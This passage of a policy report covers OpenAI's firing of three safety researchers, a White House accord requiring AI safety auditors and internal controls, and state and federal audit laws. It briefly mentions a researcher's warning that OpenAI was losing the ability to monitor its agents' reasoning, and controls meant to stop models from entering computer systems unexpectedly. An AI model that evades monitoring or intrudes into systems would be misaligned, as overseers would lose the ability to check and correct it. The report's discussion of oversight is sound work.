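According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied. Korbak said a manager told him orally, without details, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that talking to METR was his job. He believed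 the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and the IT department had not removed it when she asked.

OpenAI says all three fired researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that their misconduct went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. It described a "significant breach of trust" and denied punishing anyone for raising safety concerns. An internal memo strongly supported the researchers' recommendations on outside evaluation, and OpenAI says a research leader shared it before the three went public. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. But those outsiders had not seen OpenAI's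 evidence, and METR declined to comment.

Without that evidence, outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since people who work closely with an outside investigator may well break a confidentiality rule, and a company may enforce its rules more strictly against people who have embarrassed it. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but METR was among the four organisations OpenAI chose in November.

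The case may still discourage other employees, whoever is right. An embedded evaluator depends on staff to explain a confusing record or mention a test that nobody wrote up. Staff will be less willing to help if they think a careless answer could end their careers. The evaluator's contract could list the kinds of information that employees may share without asking. It could also require an outside arbitrator to decide whether an employee had shared anything else before the company could dismiss them for it.

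### The White House accord

On 29 September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI signed a one-page voluntary accord at the White House. President Trump called it "morally binding". According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), each company committed to set up internal controls, form a team to run them, work with an independent external auditor, and create an independent committee to oversee the team. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

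Government officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It will also announce a process for controls that stop models from entering computer systems unexpectedly.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum standards for those controls in place and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

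Each company chooses its own auditor. The schedule makes this worse, because a company can hire the auditor a month before its independent committee first meets. At companies listed on American stock exchanges, a committee of independent directors must choose the financial auditor, so that executives don't choose who examines their accounts. AI companies could do the same by having the committee meet early enough to choose the auditor, or by letting it replace the auditor in January.

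Meta and Nvidia signed the accord although their leaders oppose a joint regulator, so leaving companies in charge may have helped attract signatures. But six companies could each hire a different auditor and set different questions, so the results might not be comparable. OpenAI says its agreements with the four assessors support its commitments under the accord, which suggests that a signatory can count an arrangement it designed itself towards those commitments.

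### California, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which covers independent verification organisations (IVOs), and a second law that creates a state register of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both laws, although OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement. Neither SB 813 nor Illinois's SB 315, which requires yearly audits of large developers, stops a developer from choosing its own evaluator.

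The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would bring IVOs into federal law. Fathom helped draft it. Freedman argues that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on the big developers for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their favour. If evaluators needed a government licence, they would risk losing it if they were caught doing this, but the same threat did not keep auditors honest in Gujarat while factories chose and paid them.
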